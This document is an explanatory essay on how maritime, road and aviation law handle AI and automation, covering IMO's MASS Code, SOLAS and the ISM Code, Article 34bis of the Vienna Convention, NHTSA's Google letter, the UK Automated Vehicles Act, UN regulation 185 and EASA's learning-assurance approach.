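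Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, raises a related problem with UNCLOS, which treats marine pollution as something that humans cause. She suggests that a spill caused directly by autonomous technology might not count as pollution. This seems unlikely, since the definition includes pollution that people cause indirectly, which would fairly clearly cover a spill from a crewless tanker that a company sent to sea.

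### From the 2021 review to a voluntary code

IMO spent several years checking its safety treaties for rules that would obstruct autonomous ships, and finished this "regulatory scoping exercise" in 2021. It distinguished four degrees of autonomy:

1. The ship has automated processes and decision support, with a crew on board to operate and control it.
2. People control the ship from elsewhere, but there are seafarers on board.
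3. People control the ship from elsewhere, and there are no seafarers on board.
4. The ship's own system makes decisions and determines actions.

For each degree of autonomy, the reviewers asked whether a rule prevented such ships from operating, and whether an interpretation, an amendment or a new instrument would best solve the problem. The same questions came up in different treaties, such as what "master" and "crew" mean without people on board, and whether a remote operator is a seafarer. Answering them treaty by treaty could have produced inconsistencies, so the reviewers favoured a single new instrument made up of goal-based rules, which set the required safety result and leave the technical means open.

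The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary, and its provisions for states and companies use the word "should" (IMO, 2026). One of its goal-based rules is that people should be able to override the navigation system by means that are simple, immediate and independent of that system. The designer decides whether they use a button or a joystick.

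According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), autonomous ships covered by the new MASS Code still have to comply with SOLAS. The code helps a flag state organise the case for equivalents and exemptions. The approval process follows IMO's existing guidelines on equivalents, and the ship's SOLAS certificates should show any equivalents the flag state has granted. A record attached to the ship's separate autonomy certificate should list every authorised deviation from the rules and the alternative solution, so an inspector in a foreign port could see, for example, that cameras have replaced the view from the bridge.

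The ship in the strait, with its officer and its collision-avoidance software, would probably fall outside the code. It belongs to the first degree of autonomy, which the 2021 review covered. But the new code applies only to cargo ships for which the flag state considers compliance with other rules impracticable or insufficient, and a fully crewed ship with advisory software can comply with SOLAS as it stands. The preamble also makes clear that enhanced automation alone does not turn a ship into an autonomous one. (The wording leaves some room for argument, because the preamble includes technology that "augments" the crew's functions, and the definition of a control action includes the analysis of information.)

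This gap is large because Boison's main concern in the Ghana Shippers' Authority journal is that a human officer or master will defer to software over their own judgement, which can happen on a ship with a full crew.

### Random, systematic and systemic hazards

Under the MASS Code, a ship's risk assessment should cover familiar hazards, such as fire, component damage and cyber incidents, and also "random, systematic, and systemic hazards". The definitions are incomplete:

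| Term | Definition in the code | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | none | a radar motor burns out |
| Systematic failure | a consequence of inadequate work processes at any stage of a system's life | developers never check whether the training data include small boats |
| Systemic failure | a result of inherent flaws or oversights in a system's structure, including unforeseen interactions, and not only of a part's malfunction | two sound programs give the rudder conflicting commands |

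The definitions of "random" and "systematic" apply to failures, whereas the risk assessment concerns hazards. For "random", a designer can use IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, which the code lists among its references. But IEC 61508 defines "systematic" somewhat differently from IMO. It identifies a systematic failure by what corrects it, which is a change to the design or a similar process, while IMO defines it as a failure caused by poor work.

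The difference matters for a learned component, such as a network that fails to recognise a barge on a long tow even though its developers followed good procedures and collected millions of examples. Nobody's work was clearly inadequate, so the error may not be systematic in IMO's sense. The code defines a "failure" as losing the ability to perform a specified function, and the network never had the ability to recognise the barge, so the error is hardly a failure either. The closest category is an inherent deficiency, under "systemic". Unlike the road vehicle standards, the code has no term for functional insufficiency, a limit that makes a system unsafe although nothing has broken.

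A careful risk assessor would probably still find the problem, because the code's definition of an unsafe state includes a system exceeding its capabilities, whether or not a part has failed. The suggested methods also include System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which does not depend on a part failing. But two flag states could classify the same weakness differently, which would make their experience harder to compare.

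The code's principle on redundancy could also mislead designers. It recommends redundant subsystems to keep a ship working after component failures, "including systemic or systematic failures", but a second copy of the same network would miss the same barge as the first. Under another, better provision, designers should consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once and rely mainly on independent layers of protection.

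### A crewless ship in fog

The code distinguishes the limits of each system, called its operational design domain, from the ship's operational envelope, which describes what the ship as a whole can safely do. A system can leave its design domain while the ship stays within its envelope, as long as other systems can make up for the loss.

Suppose a crewless cargo ship has a camera-based vision system designed for visibility of at least 2 nautical miles. The ship also has radar, and its flag state has approved it to sail at reduced speed in visibility down to half a nautical mile. (These limits are invented.) The ship sails into thickening fog:

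| Situation | State of the ship | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility is 5 miles | normal operation | All systems work within their limits |
| Visibility approaches 2 miles | normal operation | The master gets an alert that the vision system is about to leave its design domain |
| Visibility falls to 1.5 miles | degraded state | The ship continues, relying more on radar |
| Visibility falls to 0.4 miles | fallback state | The ship carries out a planned response, such as moving slowly to a waiting area, and notifies its operators |
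| The engine then fails, and the ship drifts towards a traffic lane | outside the planned fallback | The company activates a contingency plan, such as calling tugs |

The fallback state is useful because designers have to choose and test the ship's response in advance. Stopping is not always safe, since a stationary ship in a narrow channel may be more dangerous than a slow one. The code therefore calls for a risk assessment of each fallback state and, where the assessment shows a need, for several independent fallback states. The ship should be able to return to normal operation when the cause, such as fog, has cleared.

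A ship's response to fog depends on detecting it. The code recommends that each autonomous system be able to detect whether it is within its design domain, but not that a separate instrument do the checking. If the vision system estimates visibility from its own images, it may mistake fog for an empty sea, and would then neither raise an alert nor enter a degraded state. A separate visibility sensor would be an inexpensive safeguard, and a flag state could ask for one during approval.

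The arrangement also covers only the limits that the designers know about. The code's framework for describing a ship suggests limits for wind, waves, visibility, water depth and time of day. Small boats in front of a brightly lit shore are unlikely to be listed unless testers have found that they cause a problem. According to its documents, a crewless ship with the same network as the one in the strait could therefore be in normal operation until it hit the fishing boat.

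### A human master, possibly ashore

Every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and can intervene when necessary. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at any moment. A new master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. It should never be possible to control the ship from two places at once, and both the ship and the centre should show clearly where the ship is being controlled from.

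These provisions largely settle formal authority. They also partly address practical control, because people supervising the ship should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over. But the code doesn't specify how much time is ample. A ship travelling at 12 knots in visibility of 0.4 miles would reach an object at the edge of visibility in two minutes. Whether that is enough depends on what the master was doing before the alarm.

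The code does not limit how many ships one master may have, though flag states must approve a watchkeeping plan for a centre that operates several. Such a plan could easily underestimate the workload if it treats ships' problems as independent. Suppose a master is responsible for ten ships and each needs help 2 percent of the time. If these periods are unrelated, three or more ships need the master at once less than 0.1 percent of the time. But if the cause is always fog covering the strait they are all in, all ten need the master at once 2 percent of the time. Fog is then a common cause of failure in both the cameras and the human backup. The code lets operators pass alerts to other workstations, but this helps only if those workstations are staffed.

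Friedman, who worked from a late draft, sees a contradiction in requiring human oversight of functions that the code defines as operating without human intervention. She also doubts that a function could be completely autonomous in practice. The definition is compatible with oversight, since a ship can choose its own course while a person watches and can stop it. Under the adopted text, however, crew and operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. The Newcastle navigators missed a drifting compass, which suggests that many people could not do this after a long quiet watch.

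The navigation system should not change the voyage plan without the master's approval, but there is no similar provision for a turn to avoid a collision. This difference makes sense because a ship may have to turn before anyone could approve it, but it also means that the most urgent decisions depend most on the software.

### The four failure sources in the code

The MASS Code has specific provisions for some of Boison's four failure sources, but it covers others only with a general duty that an inspector would find hard to check.

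| Failure source | Specific provisions | General duties |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned incentives | none | Maintain the master's overriding authority; consider pressure and stress on people |
| Opaque algorithms | Store data for at least 30 days; record automated decisions; give investigators access | Make software transparent and explainable |
| Insufficient training of people | STCW-level qualifications; extra training for the ship and centre; joint emergency drills | Design watch duties that keep people attentive |
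| Insufficient training of models | none on training data, though testing must include full-scale trials | Ensure data quality; prevent unintended bias |
| Unclear authority | One responsible master; one place of control; a written division of tasks between people and systems | Establish clear lines of authority |

The rules on logs are among the strongest. Records should be detailed enough to fully reconstruct the ship's operation, including automated decisions and remote operations. This could preserve the list of detected ships that investigators lacked in the strait example. However, the rules do not explicitly require keeping the old software version for reruns.

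Explainability is harder to define. Read literally, a requirement that software be explainable "for all decision-making processes" would exclude most neural networks. IMO states a more modest aim, that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and its development, supported by auditable methods, data sources and documents. A supplier could probably meet this aim without explaining individual steering decisions. This may be the more useful interpretation, because there is little evidence that explanations help people catch errors.

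The code's provision on unintended bias is a single sentence that doesn't define bias or include a test for it. On a ship, bias might mean that a network detects steel cargo ships more reliably than wooden fishing boats. A flag state could ask the supplier for separate detection rates by type of vessel, although the code does not require it to. These rates would also reveal sparse training data.

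The provisions for training people are much more detailed. Remote operators need additional training in remote operations, an assessment of their knowledge and experience, and familiarisation with each ship assigned to them. If some crew remain on board, they should practise responding to emergencies and system failures with the operators ashore. Remote operators should take part in realistic trials before the ship gets its certificates. These trials could also test the handover between people and software.

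Software updates are a weak point. An additional survey should follow major modifications, such as updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability. Retraining a neural network might affect none of these and still change which boats it detects. The company should at least re-evaluate its description of the ship's operations after any software change, but it could do this on paper, without repeating the tests.

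The code contains very little on misaligned incentives. No provision covers bonuses, delay penalties or the financial consequences of a thinner safety margin, so a company could comply fully and still pay its ships' masters more for interrupting the software less often.

### What SOLAS already required of companies

SOLAS took some account of incentives and authority before AI. On 6 March 1987, the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the officer who should have checked them was also expected on the bridge before departure. The master could not see the doors from there, and managers had turned down requests from masters for an indicator light. One manager had written to staff at Zeebrugge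 urging them to pressure officers to leave early.

The British inquiry blamed the company's management as well as the crew. Haste was rewarded, responsibility was unclear, and the master lacked the information to notice the mistake. These problems can arise without an algorithm. The disaster helped persuade states to adopt the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which SOLAS made binding in stages from 1998.

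The ISM Code requires shipping companies to run a safety management system, give masters and crew the training they need, and appoint a person ashore with direct access to the highest level of management. The safety management system must establish that the master has overriding authority over safety decisions. A separate SOLAS rule forbids the owner, the charterer, the company or anyone else from preventing or restricting a decision that the master considers necessary for safety at sea.

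Existing rules therefore cover training and authority, at least within the shipping company. If a company expects its officers to follow software unless they have a clear reason not to, an ISM auditor can ask whether that procedure respects the master's authority and whether officers have learned in which situations the software fails.

The existing rules are weaker on the other two sources. A company that punishes a master for refusing a risky manoeuvre may be restricting the master's decision, but it is less clear whether a port does so by charging its usual fee for a missed slot. The ISM Code barely addresses opacity. It requires companies to identify equipment whose "sudden operational failure" could be hazardous, but software that keeps running and recommends a turn towards a fishing boat has not suddenly failed.

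The ISM Code applies to the company that operates the ship, not to the software supplier or the port. The MASS Code adds duties for software developers, whose products should be auditable and traceable to them. But it classifies ports and vessel traffic services as third parties not involved in the ship's operation, which poorly describes a traffic service whose software in effect decides when ships enter a channel.

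### Reinterpretation or binding rules?

Boison wants states to keep SOLAS's principle of human responsibility and to "reinterpret and reinforce" it where machines influence safety decisions. He treats the problem as mainly institutional, because better software would not settle who has authority over whom. Reinterpretation could apply to ships already at sea, including crewed ships with advisory software, without waiting for a new treaty text.

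For such ships, agreeing on how to interpret a few existing rules could help a lot. The Maritime Safety Committee could agree that penalising a master for rejecting software advice on safety grounds restricts the master's decision. It could also agree that the ISM rule on hazardous equipment failures covers seriously wrong advice from software. The second interpretation stretches the word "sudden", but it fits the rule's purpose. Auditors could then ask every company that uses collision-avoidance software what it does about wrong advice.

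Interpreting SOLAS works less well for a ship without a crew. A helmsman at a remote console may fairly count as "available without delay", but if a ship steers itself and nobody ashore is ready to take the helm, nobody fills the helmsman's role. Flag states could also interpret the rules differently, and owners might register their ships in the most lenient state. A port inspector would have little basis for detaining a ship that followed its own flag state's interpretation.

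Binding rules would give inspectors a common standard and help countries with few specialists, but the help would be limited where a country lacks people to apply them. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records the view that many developing countries have too little technical expertise and regulatory preparation to oversee autonomous ships effectively. A binding code would therefore have to come with training and shared test results.

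The case against making the code binding at once is that there is little experience to base it on. Japan told the committee about trials with four ships and two remote operations centres, which is useful but far too few to show how often fallback states fail. Rules written now might require the wrong safeguards or rule out better ones. IMO's compromise is to collect experience under the voluntary code and then write a binding version:

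| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Begin designing the "experience-building phase" |
| 2028 | Start developing the binding code and the SOLAS amendments |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adopt the binding code and a new SOLAS chapter XVI |
| 1 January 2032 | Binding code enters into force |

SOLAS requires at least a year for objections and another six months before an amendment enters into force, so the 18 months between the last two dates is the minimum. IMO also normally brings SOLAS amendments into force only once every four years, so a short delay in 2030 could postpone the binding code to 2036. According to IMO, several delegations called the present dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The committee kept its target but accepted that it might have to revisit it.

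The experience-building phase will be useful only if states report comparable information. The working group ran out of time to discuss the phase's design in May, and the committee plans to return to it at its next session. That session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026). The planned tasks include a reporting template and a data repository. A good template would cover hours sailed as well as incidents, so that analysts could calculate incident rates. It could also cover how often each ship entered a fallback state, how long the master took to respond, and whether anyone had a commercial reason to keep the ship moving.

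## How road treaties and aircraft certification make room for AI

Road law, like SOLAS, has had to deal with the absence of a human at the controls. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and traffic law has mostly assumed that crashes come from driver error or equipment faults. Governments have used at least four legal techniques to allow self-driving cars. Aviation regulators started from a better position because they have long treated development mistakes separately from broken parts and pilot error, but their method of catching those mistakes assumes that people wrote the software.

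### Article 34bis and the duty to have a driver

A deeming clause makes the law treat a requirement as met even if it literally is not. Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention does this for the duty to have a driver. Eight countries proposed the wording in the *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), where countries negotiate most international vehicle rules. The United Nations circulated the amendment in January 2021 and recorded its acceptance a year later. It took effect in July 2022.

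The clause applies only while an automated driving system is in use, and the system has to meet three conditions:

- It does all the real-time work of driving on a sustained basis, including steering, watching the road and planning manoeuvres. Ford's BlueCruise would not qualify, because the driver has to watch the road.
- It complies with the technical rules for vehicles in the country where it is driving, including any international rules that apply there.
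- It complies with that country's law on operating such vehicles.

The effect applies only within the country's borders. If a driverless lorry crosses from a country that allows it into one with no law on automated driving, it breaks the rule that it must have a driver, even though it drives the same way as before. UNECE explains that, because of this limit, no country has to accept automated vehicles merely because another country allows them.

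Article 34bis leaves the category of driver error largely unchanged, but there is no longer a person in the driver's role. If a driverless lorry runs a red light, the article does not make the manufacturer, the owner or anyone else the driver, so national law has to decide who is responsible. Equipment matters more than before, because the lorry can lawfully travel without a driver only while its automated driving system complies with the rules. A software update that broke a technical rule could make a trip unlawful even if the lorry drove perfectly.

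### What NHTSA told Google in 2016

The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention. Its obstacles to driverless cars were in the federal vehicle safety standards, which define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering controls. In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, how these standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA (2016) replied that it was more reasonable to call the software the driver, since no occupant could drive such a car.

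This solved less than headlines at the time suggested. An interpretation can clarify a rule but cannot contradict its plain words, and NHTSA found three kinds of obstacle that remained:

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| The wording assumes a human body | The brakes must have a foot control, and the driver's hand or foot must be able to switch the headlamp beam |
| The test measures a part the car lacks | The stability test refers to the angle of the steering wheel |
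| NHTSA had no way to check the software | Sensors could replace mirrors, but no test showed whether they gave the software an adequate view |

The third obstacle was an NHTSA policy. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but NHTSA told Google that it could not accept a certification it had no means of verifying. NHTSA explicitly superseded that statement in a later notice, and a manufacturer can now certify a car even if the car's design makes NHTSA's test procedure impossible to carry out. This removes a legal barrier, but it doesn't give NHTSA a test for whether the software detects enough of the road behind the car.

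Removing the first obstacle requires an amendment or an exemption. In 2022 NHTSA adapted its crash-protection standards to vehicles without steering wheels, and in September 2025 the government announced plans to amend the standards on gear displays, lamps, and windscreen wipers and defrosters. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* covers research on how 81 of the standards apply to new vehicle designs. In July 2026 the agency also began collecting comments for new guidance on automated driving, including safety management and remote assistance, but companies will not have to follow it. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the topics.

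In the letter, NHTSA described Google's software as an item of motor vehicle equipment that was driving the car, which puts it in both of the old categories, driver and equipment. A bad driving decision can then be both a driver's error and an equipment problem. This suits NHTSA, which has power over defective equipment but does not license drivers, and it fits the later use of recalls to correct how robotaxis drive. The letter does not settle who pays a traffic fine, because it interprets only the vehicle standards.

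### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK is a party to the Vienna Convention, and its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 answers the question that Article 34bis leaves to national law. The Act, which mainly applies in England, Wales and Scotland, lets the government authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally. The government must write safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. Three parties then share what used to be the driver's duties:

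| Party | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer | How the vehicle drives itself, including after updates |
| Licensed operator, for journeys with nobody on board in charge | Overseeing the journey and dealing with problems such as a breakdown |
| User-in-charge, a person on board who can take over | Taking over when asked, and duties unrelated to driving, such as insurance |

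If a car is driving itself and runs a red light while its user-in-charge is reading, the user commits no offence. The Act calls the event a traffic infraction, meaning something that would have been an offence or incurred a penalty if a person had been driving. The regulator can then fine the authorised company, require changes or suspend the authorisation, without first proving that a part was broken. The Act therefore keeps driver error as a category but makes a company responsible for it.

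The split of responsibility is less clear at a handover. When the car asks the user to take over, the user's immunity lasts for a set transition period, after which the user is responsible for the driving again. The car must also be able to cope safely if the user fails to respond. Since takeover times vary widely, the length of that period will largely determine how often users are blamed when they were not ready to take over. A longer period would protect users, provided the car can drive safely until it ends.

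Other parts of the Act deal with problems seen in the Cruise case. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information can commit a crime, with heavier penalties if the vehicle later kills or seriously injures someone. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do under Annex 13. An injured person can usually claim from the vehicle's insurer under a 2018 law, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

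Most of this still depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government brought forward small pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026, using a permit scheme in the Act, but still aimed for full implementation in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the division of duties will not be tested in ordinary use until more than three years after the Act passed.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

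The UK Act sets out who must keep a car safe, while the new UN regulation covers the evidence a manufacturer must produce. Countries agreed on the regulation at UNECE's vehicle forum in June 2026. They also agreed on a parallel global technical regulation for countries that do not approve vehicles before sale, such as the United States.

The UN regulation, number 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* expected it to take effect in about a month. However, the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. The forum also amended about 90 existing vehicle regulations, partly to allow for cars without traditional controls. NHTSA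 could not avoid this slow process of amending rules by reinterpreting the word "driver".

According to UN News (2026), the software must drive at least as well as a competent human. The regulation does not turn this into a number. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces UN session reports, records that the drafters relied less on pass/fail tests than on three continuing duties:

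- The manufacturer runs a safety management system covering development, production and use.
- It writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- It monitors cars on the road and reports certain events to the authorities.

The duties are meant to work together. For example, a manufacturer might claim in its safety case that a car always waits for a stopped school bus, and support the claim with simulations and track tests. If a car on the road stops and then drives around a bus, the claim is wrong or the tests missed something. The manufacturer has to investigate, report the event and use the findings to revise its hazard analysis. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the safety case as the centre of the parallel global text.

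Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the broad classes of reportable event as "critical and significant occurrences". An annex lists more specific types. Working papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs and on related pages of the site show that they include:

- collisions, which count as critical occurrences
- failure to meet the driving requirements
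- failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the regulation's term for a fallback state, when one is necessary
- performance problems that pose an unreasonable risk
- maintenance and repair problems
- cyber security problems

Only some of these resemble the old categories. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes the example of a workshop that ignores repair instructions, which is ordinary human error. Performance problems are closer to functional insufficiency, since the proposed guidance includes performance limitations. The incident in which a Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin would probably be reportable too, as a failure to meet the driving requirements, even though the car hit nobody.

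The experts have argued over what counts as a failure. One draft of the guidance listed collisions as an example of failure to meet the driving requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* summarises an objection that some collisions are unavoidable or another road user's fault. Removing the example seems right, since authorities will receive collision reports anyway and a count of failures should not include collisions in which someone else hits a parked car.

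The fallback type has a more worrying gap. According to a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the regulation does not require a report under that type when a car reaches its fallback state but stops in an unsafe place. So a robotaxi could stop on a railway crossing and still count as having reached a fallback state. The experts have postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a collision. They hope the guidance will be adopted in March 2027.

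The regulation is also less settled on suppliers. UK officials have considered letting authorities approve the driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier could sell one approved system to several manufacturers. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the officials warn that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear.

### How aviation handles development errors

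Aircraft certification accounts for mistakes made long before a flight. Engineers calculate failure rates for physical parts, and the most severe failures, which would probably destroy the aircraft, may occur only about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers don't calculate a rate for mistakes in specifying, designing or programming a system, but the severity of the possible result determines how rigorously they must develop it. Under DO-178C, the main guidelines for airborne software, the strictest level has 71 objectives, and the lowest level with any objectives has 26.

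Tracing is central to these objectives. Suppose a requirement calls for a warning whenever the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. Engineers trace it to a more detailed requirement, to the lines of code that carry it out and to the tests that check them. They also trace in the other direction, so a line of code with no requirement behind it stands out as a possible unwanted function. At the strictest level, testers must also show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough here:

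| Gear up? | Below 500 feet? | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no |

This process can reveal little about a neural network. Pai's NASA paper describes one that looks for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. Its code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and processing a single photograph may execute nearly all of it. Testers could therefore report almost complete code coverage after one image but learn almost nothing about which signs the network recognises. That depends on the network's parameters, which engineers cannot trace to a requirement such as "recognise the sign in rain".

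The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to extend the tracing to data. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025, contains its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They build on an approach that EASA calls learning assurance, which works roughly as follows:

1. Developers define what the component must do and the conditions in which it must do it.
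2. They derive requirements for the data from those conditions, then collect, label and check the data.
3. They train the model and measure its performance on data they kept aside.
4. They install the trained model on the aircraft's hardware and check that it still performs as it did.
5. They verify the result against the original requirements and check again that the data and the training process were adequate.

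If the operating conditions include wet taxiways at night, for example, an assessor can check how many signs in the training and test data fit that description. A condition with no examples reveals a gap, much as a requirement with no code reveals a missing function in ordinary software. The proposal also covers how people work with the AI. It applies only to AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA still has to turn it into final specifications and fit them into the rules for each field of aviation.

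Learning assurance treats insufficient training of a model as a development error, whereas no accident category for equipment or people fits it well. But tracing a requirement to 5,000 photographs shows only that the developers supplied examples. The network may still have learned something else from them, such as the colour of the grass beside the signs. Developers therefore have to measure how often it errs, which brings back the failure rates that aviation's process was designed to avoid. These measurements can support a modest target like Pai's for taxiing aircraft, but not one failure in a billion hours, which would take three billion hours of failure-free testing to demonstrate. Functions that critical would still need a conventional safeguard around the network.

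### Speed, responsibility and prevention

The four road techniques differ most in how much they leave for someone else to do:

| Technique | Time taken | Who answers for bad driving | Help in preventing the next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeming clause (Article 34bis) | 18 months from circulation to effect | left to national law | none of its own |
| Interpretation letter (Google) | 12 weeks | in practice the manufacturer, through defect law | little |
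| New responsible party (UK Act) | over three years from passage to planned full implementation | a named company | fines, required changes and inspectors |
| Process and evidence duties (UN regulation) | about a decade of preparation | the manufacturer, but only to the authorities | audits and reports from the road |

NHTSA could answer by letter in twelve weeks because it changed none of the standards, and work on amending them was still going on ten years later. Article 34bis was also fairly quick for a treaty, because its drafters avoided the hard questions about safety and blame. Aviation is slower. EASA's specifications would help prevent failures but would change little about who is responsible for them, since aviation already assigns responsibility to approved designers, manufacturers and operators.

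The UK Act is the clearest about responsibility, which could also help prevent failures by reducing the costs shifted onto others. But a regulator can't learn from penalties alone what to correct. The UN regulation should provide more of that information, although the manufacturer writes both the safety case and the reports, and a company under commercial pressure may leave out the most awkward facts. Combining the two approaches looks stronger than using either alone, particularly if inspectors can obtain the car's data directly.

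Countries can combine the road treaty, the UN regulation and national law without much conflict. If Britain applies the UN regulation once its own Act is fully in force, Article 34bis will allow a car to travel there without a human driver, the UN regulation will supply much of the safety evidence, and the Act will identify the company responsible if the car runs a red light. The United States will find the UN approach harder to adopt. Sidley points out that a flexible safety case does not meet the federal requirement that vehicle standards be specific and objective, and expects that the country will almost certainly not copy the global text into its rules.

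Even the combined approach depends on finding out why a car made a mistake. Some developers are moving to end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Investigators may then have no separate list of detected objects to check after a crash. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN experts consider special requirements for such systems, because their decisions can be hard to reproduce and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. The group that will take up the proposal has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.
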